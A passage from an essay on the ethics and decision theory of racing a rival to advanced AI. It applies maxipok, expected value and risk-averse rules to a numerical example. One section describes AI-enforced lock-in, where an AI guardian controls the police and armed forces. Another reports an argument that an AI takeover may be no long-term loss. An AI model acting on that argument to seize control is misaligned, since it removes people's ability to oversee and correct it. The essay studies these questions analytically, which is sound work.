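Here *x* is the action and *b* is a baseline, which in the paper means wasting whatever time or money one controls. ΔEV_x is how much the action raises expected value above the baseline. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if one takes it and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline.

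The term (P_x − P_b) × K_b is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The term P_x × (K_x − K_b) is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse. The two terms sum to P_x × K_x − P_b × K_b, the difference in expected value.

In the running example, with holding back as the baseline, racing has the following impact:

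Existential impact: (0.82 − 0.90) × 0.76 = −0.061

Trajectory impact: 0.82 × (0.88 − 0.76) = +0.098

Overall impact: +0.038, allowing for rounding

Racing lowers the chance of survival, but the gain in the quality of the future outweighs that loss. The size of the net gain depends on how good the future would be if the rival won.

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Existential impact of racing | Trajectory impact of racing | Overall |
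|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.078 | +0.012 | −0.065 |
| 0.8 | −0.070 | +0.049 | −0.021 |
| 0.6 | −0.061 | +0.098 | +0.038 |
| 0.3 | −0.046 | +0.172 | +0.126 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the existential impact falls by less than half, while the trajectory impact grows fourteenfold. Most of the disagreement about racing is therefore about trajectory impact, which maxipok leaves out.

How much it leaves out depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the rival's victory is worthless. Racing then has a total impact of +0.214, however that victory is classified. If the victory counts as survival, the total combines an existential impact of −0.032 with a trajectory impact of +0.246. If it counts as a catastrophe, all of the impact is existential.

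MacAskill and Assadi use the split to restate maxipok as a claim that could be false. In their version, when a decision is among those with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. The running example would be a counterexample, because racing is better overall but worse for survival.

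In their own counterexample, Strong World Government, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian controls reduce the future's value by 5%. Its existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Forming the government resembles holding back, since both reduce the danger but lead to a less good future. The numbers are stipulated, though, and changing them can change the verdict. The government would break even if the bioterrorism risk were 5%. It would also break even at a 1% risk if the controls had only a one in five chance of lasting, because the expected loss would then be about 1%.

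### Would surviving societies converge?

One argument for Dichotomy comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course. On MacAskill and Assadi's reading, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%. They compare this to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

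If the rival's society would start close enough to converge, *v* is near 1 and there is little reason to race, but if it would start too far away, *v* is near 0. The convergence argument therefore supports holding back only if one is fairly optimistic about the rival.

The obvious difficulty is that a dictator who never dies might discover what is morally valuable and not care. If discovering it would change the dictator's motives, the dictator could avoid the discovery for that reason. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that societies without a dictator could also fail to work out what is good, or be bound by their predecessors' decisions.

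According to one economic argument, even selfish rulers would end up doing good. Suppose a person's preferences have the form U = f(x) + g(y), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of *x* brings less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of *y* brings roughly the same amount. As an invented example, let f(x) = 1,000 ln(x) and g(y) = 0.01y. This person will spend the first 100,000 on themselves and everything beyond that on moral goals. With a fortune of one million, 90% goes to moral goals, and with a billion, 99.99% does. The future's rulers could be vastly richer than that, so even if they cared only faintly about doing good, they might spend most of the galaxy's resources on it.

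MacAskill and Assadi have two main replies. The first is that some selfish wishes are never satisfied, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. The second is that moral goals can be mistaken, so that the surplus goes to something like endless temples to a god. One reader answered that people who want to do *whatever is right* should move closer together as they share evidence and arguments, because they are all uncertain about the same question. People who simply want to help chickens, or cows, have no such reason to converge. This is a good reply, but people who want to do what is right could still converge on a wrong answer, and a ruler whose power is secure need not join the discussion.

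Convergence could also fail if, as *No Easy Eutopia* argues, most achievable value lies in a narrow range of feasible outcomes that a society would probably reach only by aiming for them. A narrow range does not by itself make success unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

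So it matters a lot whether the winner would try to find out what is good. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, suggests that if power is concentrated, the leaders' values matter most, especially how they prefer to work out what to do, such as whether they use new technology to become wiser. An advocate of racing would then have to compare the particular people likely to be in charge on each side. The usual contrast between democracy and dictatorship gives only partial information about them.

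### Does value have a low ceiling?

Dichotomy could also be true because a nearly perfect future is easy to reach. On one such view, *bounded total utilitarianism*, the value of an outcome is

V = f(total well-being)

where *f* always rises with total well-being but flattens out as it approaches an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, almost any large and happy civilization gets close to it.

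Many people's intuitions fit this view. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people at a time, free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. Hardly anyone would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. A ceiling on value also explains why it can be reasonable to refuse a tiny chance of an astronomically large prize.

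A low ceiling on value could reverse the conclusion about racing. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, is an S-shaped function with a limit of 1. If the preferred side's victory would produce 3 units of well-being and the rival's 60% as much, or 1.8, the function gives them values of 0.995 and 0.947. The value of the rival's victory relative to the preferred side's, *v*, therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and the break-even added risk falls from 12.3 points to 1.4. Racing adds 8 points, so it is no longer worth the risk.

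A ceiling has this effect only within a limited range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the world is not near it already, or survival would add little. How near a future comes also depends on how much well-being exists elsewhere in the universe. If alien civilizations already contain a great deal, humanity's contribution may be so small that the curve is nearly straight across it. Suppose others have already contributed 1 unit and humanity would add 0.03 under the preferred side or 0.018 under the rival. The same function then gives a *v* of about 0.61, and racing passes the test again. It seems absurd that the case for racing China should depend on how much well-being aliens have, and MacAskill and Assadi regard this kind of dependence as a serious problem for bounded views.

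They also doubt that badness has a limit in the way that goodness might. If it doesn't, futures could vary enormously in how bad they are and would no longer fall into the two clusters.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The last argument for Dichotomy relies on what MacAskill and Assadi call Extremity of the Best. They use "valorium" to mean whatever good yields the most moral value per unit of resources. If only conscious pleasure matters, valorium might be whatever computation produces the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than nearly everything else a civilization is likely to produce, a future without it is worth almost nothing compared with a future that has it.

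A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes that even today's world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, which would put it in the bad cluster.

To make the claim testable in principle, *Beyond Existential Risk* requires the ordinary positive uses of resources to be worth, on average, less than a thousandth of the best ones. The comparison has to be with *likely* uses. General Motors produces cars even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars, so the fact that nearly all possible arrangements are worthless doesn't show that the likely ones are.

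Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the best experiences are far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described the moments around his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Both could be true if experiences of the same kind differ modestly while some kinds are far better than others.

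MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Preferring the guarantee suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best that people have now. But humans did not evolve to be happy, so our imagination may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, which seems right given how little the evidence covers.

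If Extremity of the Best is true, both sides will probably miss most of the value. Suppose the preferred side has a 10% chance of making the best use of the future and the rival has a 6% chance. Racing gives a 7.2% chance of success overall, and holding back gives 6.8%. Maxipok now favours racing, because the difference between 10% and 6% matters as much as the difference between 1 and 0.6 did before. Nobody knows these probabilities to within four percentage points, so someone who accepts Extremity of the Best has little reason to be confident in either choice.

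### Shared resources and uncertain theories

The examples so far have assumed a single ruler with a single set of aims. Resources could instead be divided among groups, with some producing valorium and others building temples. The value of the future could then be anything from nearly zero to the maximum, depending on how the resources are divided. Individuals may split their own budgets in the same way. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a strong objection to Dichotomy even if societies tend to converge or the best uses are extreme, because one large group outside the good cluster is enough to produce an intermediate result.

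Dividing resources between the two sides also makes it less important who wins. Suppose the preferred side uses everything it controls perfectly and the rival harmlessly wastes everything it controls. If the winner gets 80% of the resources, the rival's victory is a quarter as good as the preferred side's, and racing passes the expected-value test comfortably. If the winner gets 55%, the rival's victory is 82% as good, and racing fails the test. The threshold is a winner's share of about 58%. So someone who thinks the rival's civilization is completely worthless could still have reason not to race, provided the loser keeps a substantial share.

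One reader thought that division might support Dichotomy after all. If thousands of groups each chose separately, good and bad choices would average out, most surviving futures would have similar total value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This objection holds for a very fragmented future but is weaker for a contest between two governments or a handful of companies, where one actor's share could be large enough to move the average.

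The other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Averaging a prediction that outcomes fall into two clusters with a prediction that they are spread out puts some probability in the middle, so someone who is unsure about Dichotomy should not plan as if it were true. Suppose a decision-maker is sure the future is all-or-nothing and gives the rival a 20% chance of ruining it. The rival's victory is then worth 0.8 on average, and holding back is better than racing. If the same person is only 50% confident in Dichotomy, and otherwise expects the rival's future to be reliably worth 0.6, the average falls to 0.7 and racing is slightly better.

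This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the preferred side's victory would be worth ten times as much in an all-or-nothing world, that possibility should get ten times the weight, and the average rises to about 0.78, which favours holding back again. It is also unclear whether it makes sense to compare theories of value on one scale. MacAskill and Assadi note that letting high-stakes theories dominate also leads to a regress. If the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than the others, it might also be a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion, and the decision ends up depending on the least plausible theory.

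### Would the winner's influence last?

Surviving futures could differ greatly for a few centuries and still converge. Empires fall and official doctrines lose their believers, so perhaps every influence short of extinction eventually fades. Who won the AI race would then have almost no effect on the value of a future lasting billions of years.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the past is a poor guide here, because the causes of constant change may be ending. Rulers have always died, failed to control what their successors wanted, and faced inventions and invasions they had not foreseen. Advanced AI could remove each of these limits.

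The best-developed mechanism is a government that AI enforces. It would work roughly as follows.

1. The dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI whose goal is to uphold it.
2. It gives that AI authority over the police and the armed forces, which by then consist mostly of other AI systems and robots designed to obey the same constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
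4. Whenever a working copy might have drifted from its purpose, it loads the original and compares them.

Forethought likens the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. A ruler could also copy itself. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he might have filled the Politburo and the police with copies. Later rulers could design their citizens to approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. A lack of visible repression would then be poor evidence that a regime could still change.

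Space settlement could let several powers become permanent at once. Stars are so far apart that attackers would struggle to hit a target, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is that much easier than attack, whoever first holds a star system may keep it indefinitely. A first-come, first-served rule would benefit the strongest power at the time most, while an auction would favour the richest. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies, so powers could divide up these systems soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. A lead in rockets could matter even earlier. On a podcast, Forethought has discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch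 capacity, and whether the country could use it to shut rivals out of space.

None of this needs to be ready when someone wins. A regime secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though it derives neither probability from data.

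Readers raised some doubts about permanence. An AI guardian would keep learning, and new evidence could change how it pursues its goals or even how it understands the words in its constitution. Rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, and if the guardian did so, the regime could eventually escape its own controls by chance. Checking copies against an original addresses drift better than changes in meaning, because a guardian that never updated its concepts might be unable to apply an old text to a new world.

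Suppose a rival would produce a future worth 0.3 if it became entrenched, but a future worth 1 if its influence faded. Racing then has the higher expected value only if the chance of entrenchment is above about 39%. If the entrenched future would be worth 0.6, the chance must be above 68%.

Someone who thinks that all such influence washes out should set *v* at 1, which seems to favour holding back but also weakens the reason to fear catastrophe. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilization. Calling that a long-term loss requires predicting that this civilization would be worse than a human one, and Forethought sees no strong reason to trust that prediction while refusing to compare an American-led future with a Chinese-led one. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the sceptic should maximize the chance that civilization *originating from humans* survives, including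 any built by AI. That rule gives no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, so if the only danger from racing is a takeover of this kind, racing and holding back are equally good over the long run.

Even extinction might lose less value than it seems. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop technology if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nothing on Earth did. If these successors would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than people usually assume. In the running example, a sceptic who accepts that and thinks the two sides equally good would still hold back, but would gain 0.02 by doing so instead of 0.08.

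Believing that influence can last does not automatically favour racing either. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends work on any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Its suggestions include international limits on computing power to postpone irreversible decisions, and institutions that no single country or company dominates. Both would make a race less decisive. In *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi add that their argument does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

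### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false. Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules the same people might adopt. Showing that better actions exist is not enough, because people also need a practical way to find them.

This is a serious defence for a government considering a race. Expected value gives better advice than maxipok if the government estimates *v* accurately, but governments have strong motives to think badly of their rivals. A government that underestimates *v* by 0.2 will race whenever the true figure is below about 0.93, although it should race only below 0.73. Maxipok gives the better answer between those two figures, but not below 0.73 unless it counts the rival's victory as a catastrophe. Which rule does better overall depends on how often *v* is high enough to make racing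 a mistake, and on how far governments misjudge it.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy could be enough to guide many decisions. Most things whose lock-in would predictably make the future worse might leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been, and would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. There are exceptions, such as splitting the universe evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

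The weaker claim is more plausible and would bring maxipok and expected value closer together, but it does not imply that anyone should hold back. If an entrenched rival would reduce the future to a tenth of its value, racing has the higher expected value once the chance of entrenchment exceeds about 30%. Someone with a low opinion of the rival could therefore accept Cotton-Barratt's version and race because of it.

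Another reader questioned whether maxipok gives usable advice, since people disagree about whether existential risk would be reduced by slowing AI down or by pressing ahead to build it before somebody reckless does. If pressing ahead is safer, maxipok favours racing too.

Maxipok has a practical advantage that does not depend on how value is distributed across possible futures. One reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. Each side can believe that its own victory would improve the trajectory, though they cannot all be right, whereas a catastrophe would be a disaster for all of them. The same reader feared that abandoning maxipok would push people towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one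 actor settles the world's future on its own.

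## Risk-averse decision rules applied to the race

In the running example, racing has the higher expected value, 0.722 against 0.684, but many people would still refuse to race. They would say that a higher chance of a better winner is not worth an extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Maxipok can justify that refusal, but only by ignoring who wins or by counting some victories as catastrophes. A risk-averse rule lets a decision-maker care about who wins and still give catastrophe more weight than expected value does.

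In the broadest sense of the term, people are risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount of something to a gamble that yields the same amount on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Their reasons lead to different decision rules, which can favor different choices about whether to race.

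### Diminishing value

Alice's reason is that extra money is worth less to her than the money she needs first. To apply this to the race, read the rival's 0.6 as an amount: its victory would produce 60% as much of whatever makes a future good. If each extra unit of that good adds less value than the one before, the rival's world is more than 60% as valuable. The square root is a simple function of this kind, and the square root of 0.6 is about 0.775. The expected values are then

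Racing: 0.574 + 0.246 × 0.775 = 0.765

Holding back: 0.36 + 0.54 × 0.775 = 0.778

Holding back is now the better choice, and the added risk at which racing breaks even falls from 12.3 percentage points to 6.5. Racing would be better only if the rival's world contained less than 53% of the good in the preferred winner's world.

Taking the square root is still expected-value maximization, with *v* raised from 0.6 to 0.775. The ceiling on value in the argument for Dichotomy worked the same way. Anyone who arrived at 0.6 by asking which lottery would be as good as the rival's victory has already allowed for diminishing value, so taking the square root would count it twice.

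The acceptable risk can depend heavily on the shape of the well-being function. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Society chooses how long to run the AI. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If well-being levels off faster, at a rate economists often assume, the best choice is 4.5 years and a 4% risk. A still more sharply curved function lowers the acceptable risk to 2%. Jones made up the 1% annual figure for illustration, and at 2% a year the best choice under all three functions is not to use the AI at all.

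Jones compares using AI with stopping, but the same functions can compare two winners. Suppose the preferred side would make everyone ten times richer than today and the rival would make everyone six times richer. With the function that gave a 4% risk, the rival's world is 99% as good, and racing is justified only if it adds less than a third of a percentage point of risk. So anyone who wants to win mainly for prosperity has very little reason to race.

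Most advocates of racing care more about political freedom, and it is much less obvious that freedom has diminishing value. Jones makes an exception for longer lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does. If AI greatly reduced mortality, much larger extinction risks could be worth taking. That would be a reason to race only if the rival would provide life-extending treatments more slowly or withhold them.

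### Risk-weighted expected utility

Bob values every dollar equally, so expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, can explain his caution only by misdescribing how he values money. *Utility* here means the value of an outcome. Buchak's alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, takes into account not only values and probabilities but also how much the agent cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones.

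The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one. It multiplies each step by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least the middle outcome, and P₃ is the probability of getting the best one. The *risk function* r turns each probability into a weight. It never decreases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A common choice for a cautious agent is r(p) = p^k with *k* above 1, which gives each possible improvement on the worst outcome a weight lower than its probability.

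Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains *k* with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but choosing the first seems sensible. On Buchak's theory, the gamble is worth 100 × 0.5^k species to Sheila, which is less than 49 once *k* exceeds about 1.03.

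In the race, catastrophe is the worst outcome and has a value of 0, so the formula reduces to

r(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × *v* + r(chance that the preferred side wins) × (1 − *v*)

With *k* = 2, this gives

Racing: 0.82² × 0.6 + 0.574² × 0.4 = 0.535

Holding back: 0.90² × 0.6 + 0.36² × 0.4 = 0.538

Holding back comes out narrowly ahead. Squaring the probabilities widens holding back's advantage in avoiding catastrophe from 8 points to nearly 14 and shrinks racing's advantage in the chance of winning from 21.4 points to 20. The table shows the results for other values of *k* and the number of species that Sheila would find as good as a coin flip for 100.

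| *k* | Sure number of species equal to the coin flip | Racing | Holding back | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.722 | 0.684 | 12.3 points |
| 1.5 | 35 | 0.619 | 0.599 | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 25 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.406 | 0.456 | 4.8 points |

The verdict changes from racing to holding back at a *k* of about 1.95, which is very cautious. Pettigrew describes a *k* of 1.5 as moderately risk-averse, and at that level racing is still the better choice. A person who held back on these grounds would have to prefer 26 species for certain to an even chance of 100, or 65 for certain to an 80% chance of 100. Some people are that cautious, but a government would also have to decide whose caution should count. The required *k* depends heavily on *v*, however. If the rival's future were 70% as good instead of 60%, a *k* of about 1.22 would be enough.

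These results also assume that the rival's future would *reliably* be 60% as good. Suppose instead that the rival has a 60% chance of creating a future as good as the preferred side's and a 40% chance of ruining everything. The only possible values are then 1 and 0, and the chance of getting 1 is 72.2% with racing and 68.4% with holding back. Any risk function that rises with probability therefore favours racing, however large *k* is. Diminishing value makes no difference, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Both kinds of risk aversion can favour holding back in the example only if the rival's victory is a fairly safe, middling result, so someone who fears that the rival might wreck the future should not expect either kind to justify restraint.

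### The dispute over independence

The best-known argument for a theory like Buchak's comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. His example can be put as a lottery with 100 tickets and two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
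| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people choose A over B, because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is much bigger. Most also choose D over C, because D guarantees a million. No assignment of utilities lets both choices maximize expected utility. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing A means that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, and choosing D means that it is less. Buchak's theory with *k* = 2 allows both choices if $5 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

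Diminishing value can't explain these choices, since the contradiction arises whatever the utilities are. It also poorly explains caution about smaller bets. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who, however rich or poor, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If this person maximizes expected utility and no extra dollar adds more utility than the one before, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people's everyday caution about money is poor evidence that value diminishes steeply and a poor reason to raise *v*.

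*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives three ways to respond to the Allais paradox. One can give up expected utility theory, as Buchak does, or call the popular choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the choices no longer conflict with the theory.

Those who call the choices irrational usually appeal to the *sure-thing principle*, according to which a result that two options share in some circumstances should not affect which one a person prefers. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. The *independence axiom* applies the same idea to probabilities. If X is better than Y, then a 30% chance of X is better than a 30% chance of Y, provided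 the other 70% is the same in both cases.

The running example shows what it means to break this principle. Suppose that holding back ends in catastrophe in 10% of cases, and that racing would have done so too in all of them, because nobody could have made the AI safe. If the preferred side instead won safely in those cases whatever it did, and nothing else changed, expected value would rise by 0.10 for both options and racing would stay 0.038 ahead. With *k* = 2, however, the government would switch from holding back to racing, which would now score 0.690 against 0.685, even though its decision makes no difference in the cases that changed.

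This can give the government a reason to avoid information. Suppose a free study would reveal whether it is in one of the lucky cases. If it is, both options lead to the same victory. If it isn't, a government with a *k* of 2 would prefer to hold back, by 0.664 to 0.661. Holding back is therefore at least as good whatever the study finds, yet without the study the government prefers to race. If it expects the results to change its mind, it has a reason to refuse them. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Leonard Savage first introduced the sure-thing principle informally as a dominance condition, meaning roughly that what is better in every case should be better overall. The government's preference for racing conflicts with that idea.

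In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers a similar objection from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who gives an example in which a risk-averse agent turns down free information that comes with a bonus. Buchak thinks an agent can handle such cases in two ways. A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, so a resolute government could read the study and race anyway. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will prefer later and treats that as fixed, much as it would treat another person's choice. A sophisticated government would refuse the study, but on this view it wouldn't be irrational, because the better plan was never available to it.

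The sophisticated approach suits governments in one respect, since a later administration is a different decision-maker, but that doesn't make it good policy to turn down free safety research. The resolute approach avoids this problem only if the government can commit itself to a plan it will later want to abandon. Buchak's defence shows that a risk-averse agent need not be irrational, but it is less useful for finding a practical rule for a government that expects to learn more about AI every month.

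The remaining response to Allais is to include more in the description of an outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ordinary bad luck, because of the regret. If the two count as different outcomes, the popular choices no longer conflict with expected utility theory. In the race, a catastrophe that the preferred side hastened might likewise be worse than one that happened despite its restraint. There might be nobody left to regret it, so the difference would have to lie in moral responsibility. If a catastrophe after racing had a value of −0.21 instead of 0, and one after holding back stayed at 0, the two options would have equal expected value. Anyone who valued a catastrophe after racing below −0.21 would maximize expected value by holding back.

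Redescribing outcomes is useful when there is an independent reason for the new distinction, as there may be with responsibility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that decision theory becomes trivial if people can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice breaks the rules. Pettigrew once proposed a systematic method that gives an outcome a different utility depending on the gamble in which it occurs. Buchak objects that moving the zero point of the original utility scale, which should change nothing, can change how this method ranks the outcomes.

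Another objection to Buchak's theory accepts the popular choices. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that examples like the Allais lotteries treat a sum of money as a final outcome, whereas the theory is supposed to apply to everything the agent cares about. Winning a million dollars leaves open how the rest of a person's life will go. When that uncertainty is included in one natural way, the version of the theory in Buchak's book becomes risk-seeking in the Allais case. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, responds to this criticism and to another about bets that guarantee a loss. The problem is serious for the race, because "the rival wins" describes the beginning of a long and uncertain future. Treating that future as a sure 0.6 or as a gamble between 1 and 0 decided whether a *k* of 2 favoured holding back or racing.

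Allais thought that people care about the spread of possible results as well as their average. A simple version of his idea measures spread by the standard deviation and subtracts a multiple of it from the expected value. The standard deviation is 0.38 for racing and 0.29 for holding back, so holding back scores higher if the multiple is above about 0.46. But in niplav's model of a US–China race, racing had both the higher average and the smaller spread, so the same adjustment would strengthen the case for racing.

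The Allais choices give limited support to restraint, whichever side is right about independence. Much of D's appeal comes from its certainty, and neither racing nor holding back is certain to avoid catastrophe. A person who would give up a lot to eliminate a 1% risk may not feel as strongly about reducing an 18% risk to 10%.

### Maximin

*Maximin* ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. It ranks racing and holding back equally because both can end in catastrophe. If one of them could not end in catastrophe, maximin would rank it higher, however small the other's risk.

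Bostrom rejects maximin because no action can eliminate existential risk. A process that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could in principle destroy the Earth at any moment. Since every option might end in extinction, under maximin we would choose the one that is best if extinction happens. That implies we should start partying now, which Bostrom calls implausible. In the race, we would have to compare the years left before the catastrophe under each option. Racing might make those years richer and holding back might make them last longer, but neither seems a sensible basis for the decision.

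Maximin is also the most extreme form of Buchak's theory, with a risk function that gives no weight to any improvement that is less than certain. Racing and holding back tie only at this extreme, where the difference between a 10% and an 18% risk gets no weight. Under strong risk aversion short of maximin, holding back wins for any fixed *v* between 0 and 1 once *k* is large enough, and its score becomes many times higher than racing's as *k* grows. With a *k* of 10 and *v* at 0.6, it scores about two and a half times as much.

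### Minimax regret

Another rule that doesn't use probabilities is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's *regret* in a given case is the difference between its result and the best result available in that case. Assume again that racing ends in catastrophe whenever holding back does, but that any other combination of results is possible. These are the cases in which the choice matters.

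| Result of racing | Result of holding back | Regret from racing | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Preferred side wins | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | Rival wins | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rival wins | Preferred side wins | 0.4 | 0 |
| Preferred side wins | Rival wins | 0 | 0.4 |

The worst mistake a side can make by racing is to cause a catastrophe when it could have won by holding back, which loses 1. If it holds back, its worst mistake is to let the rival win, which loses 1 − *v*, or 0.4. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *v* is above 0.

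This result depends heavily on the assumption about catastrophes. Supporters of racing often say that the rival would be more careless, and niplav's model gave China a higher risk of catastrophe than the United States. If so, there may be cases in which holding back lets a reckless rival destroy the world when the preferred side could have won safely. The largest regret from holding back is then also 1, so the rule doesn't favor either option.

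Adding a third option can have the same effect, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose a negotiated pause would have saved the world in some case where racing and holding back both end in catastrophe. Racing and holding back now each have a largest regret of 1. So does the pause, if there is another case where it ends in catastrophe and holding back would have brought victory. Holding back clearly won before the pause was added, but now all three options tie, although nothing about racing or holding back has changed.

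Another weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. Suppose racing added a millionth of a percentage point to the risk and raised the chance of winning from 1% to 99%. Minimax regret would still give the same advice as long as each case in the table remained possible, though few people would follow it.

Minimax regret helps show why risk-averse rules tend to favour safety in this example. Catastrophe is the worst outcome, the preferred side's victory is the best, and the rival's victory is in between. Diminishing value moves the rival's victory closer in value to the preferred side's, and a cautious risk function gives more weight to avoiding catastrophe. None of these rules treats extinction as special, so if the rival's victory were worse than extinction, a rule that focuses on the worst outcome would focus on preventing that victory instead.

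### Ambiguity aversion

Buchak's theory assumes the decision-maker knows the probabilities or has definite estimates of them. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unclear. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second suggests they expect more than 30. Their choices make sense if they prefer to know the odds, but like the Allais choices, they violate the sure-thing principle.

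One rule for such cases is to compare the options by their lowest expected value across all plausible sets of probabilities, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The table applies this rule to the running example with *v* at 0.6. The ranges are illustrative, and the other figures are unchanged.

| What is uncertain | Lowest value for racing | Lowest value for holding back | Choice |
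|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe when racing: 8–28% | 0.634 | 0.684 | Hold back |
| Chance of winning when holding back: 20–60% | 0.722 | 0.612 | Race |
| Both of these | 0.634 | 0.612 | Race |
| Difficulty of alignment, which could double both risks | 0.563 | 0.608 | Hold back |

The verdict depends on which facts are least well known. Doubt about how dangerous racing is favours holding back, while doubt about whether a patient side can still win favours racing. The last row may be the most realistic, because the same technical problems would threaten the world whichever choice is made. If those problems turn out to be worse than expected, both risks rise, but the risk from racing rises more because it was already higher. Holding back is the better choice if both risks might be about one and a half times the central estimates.

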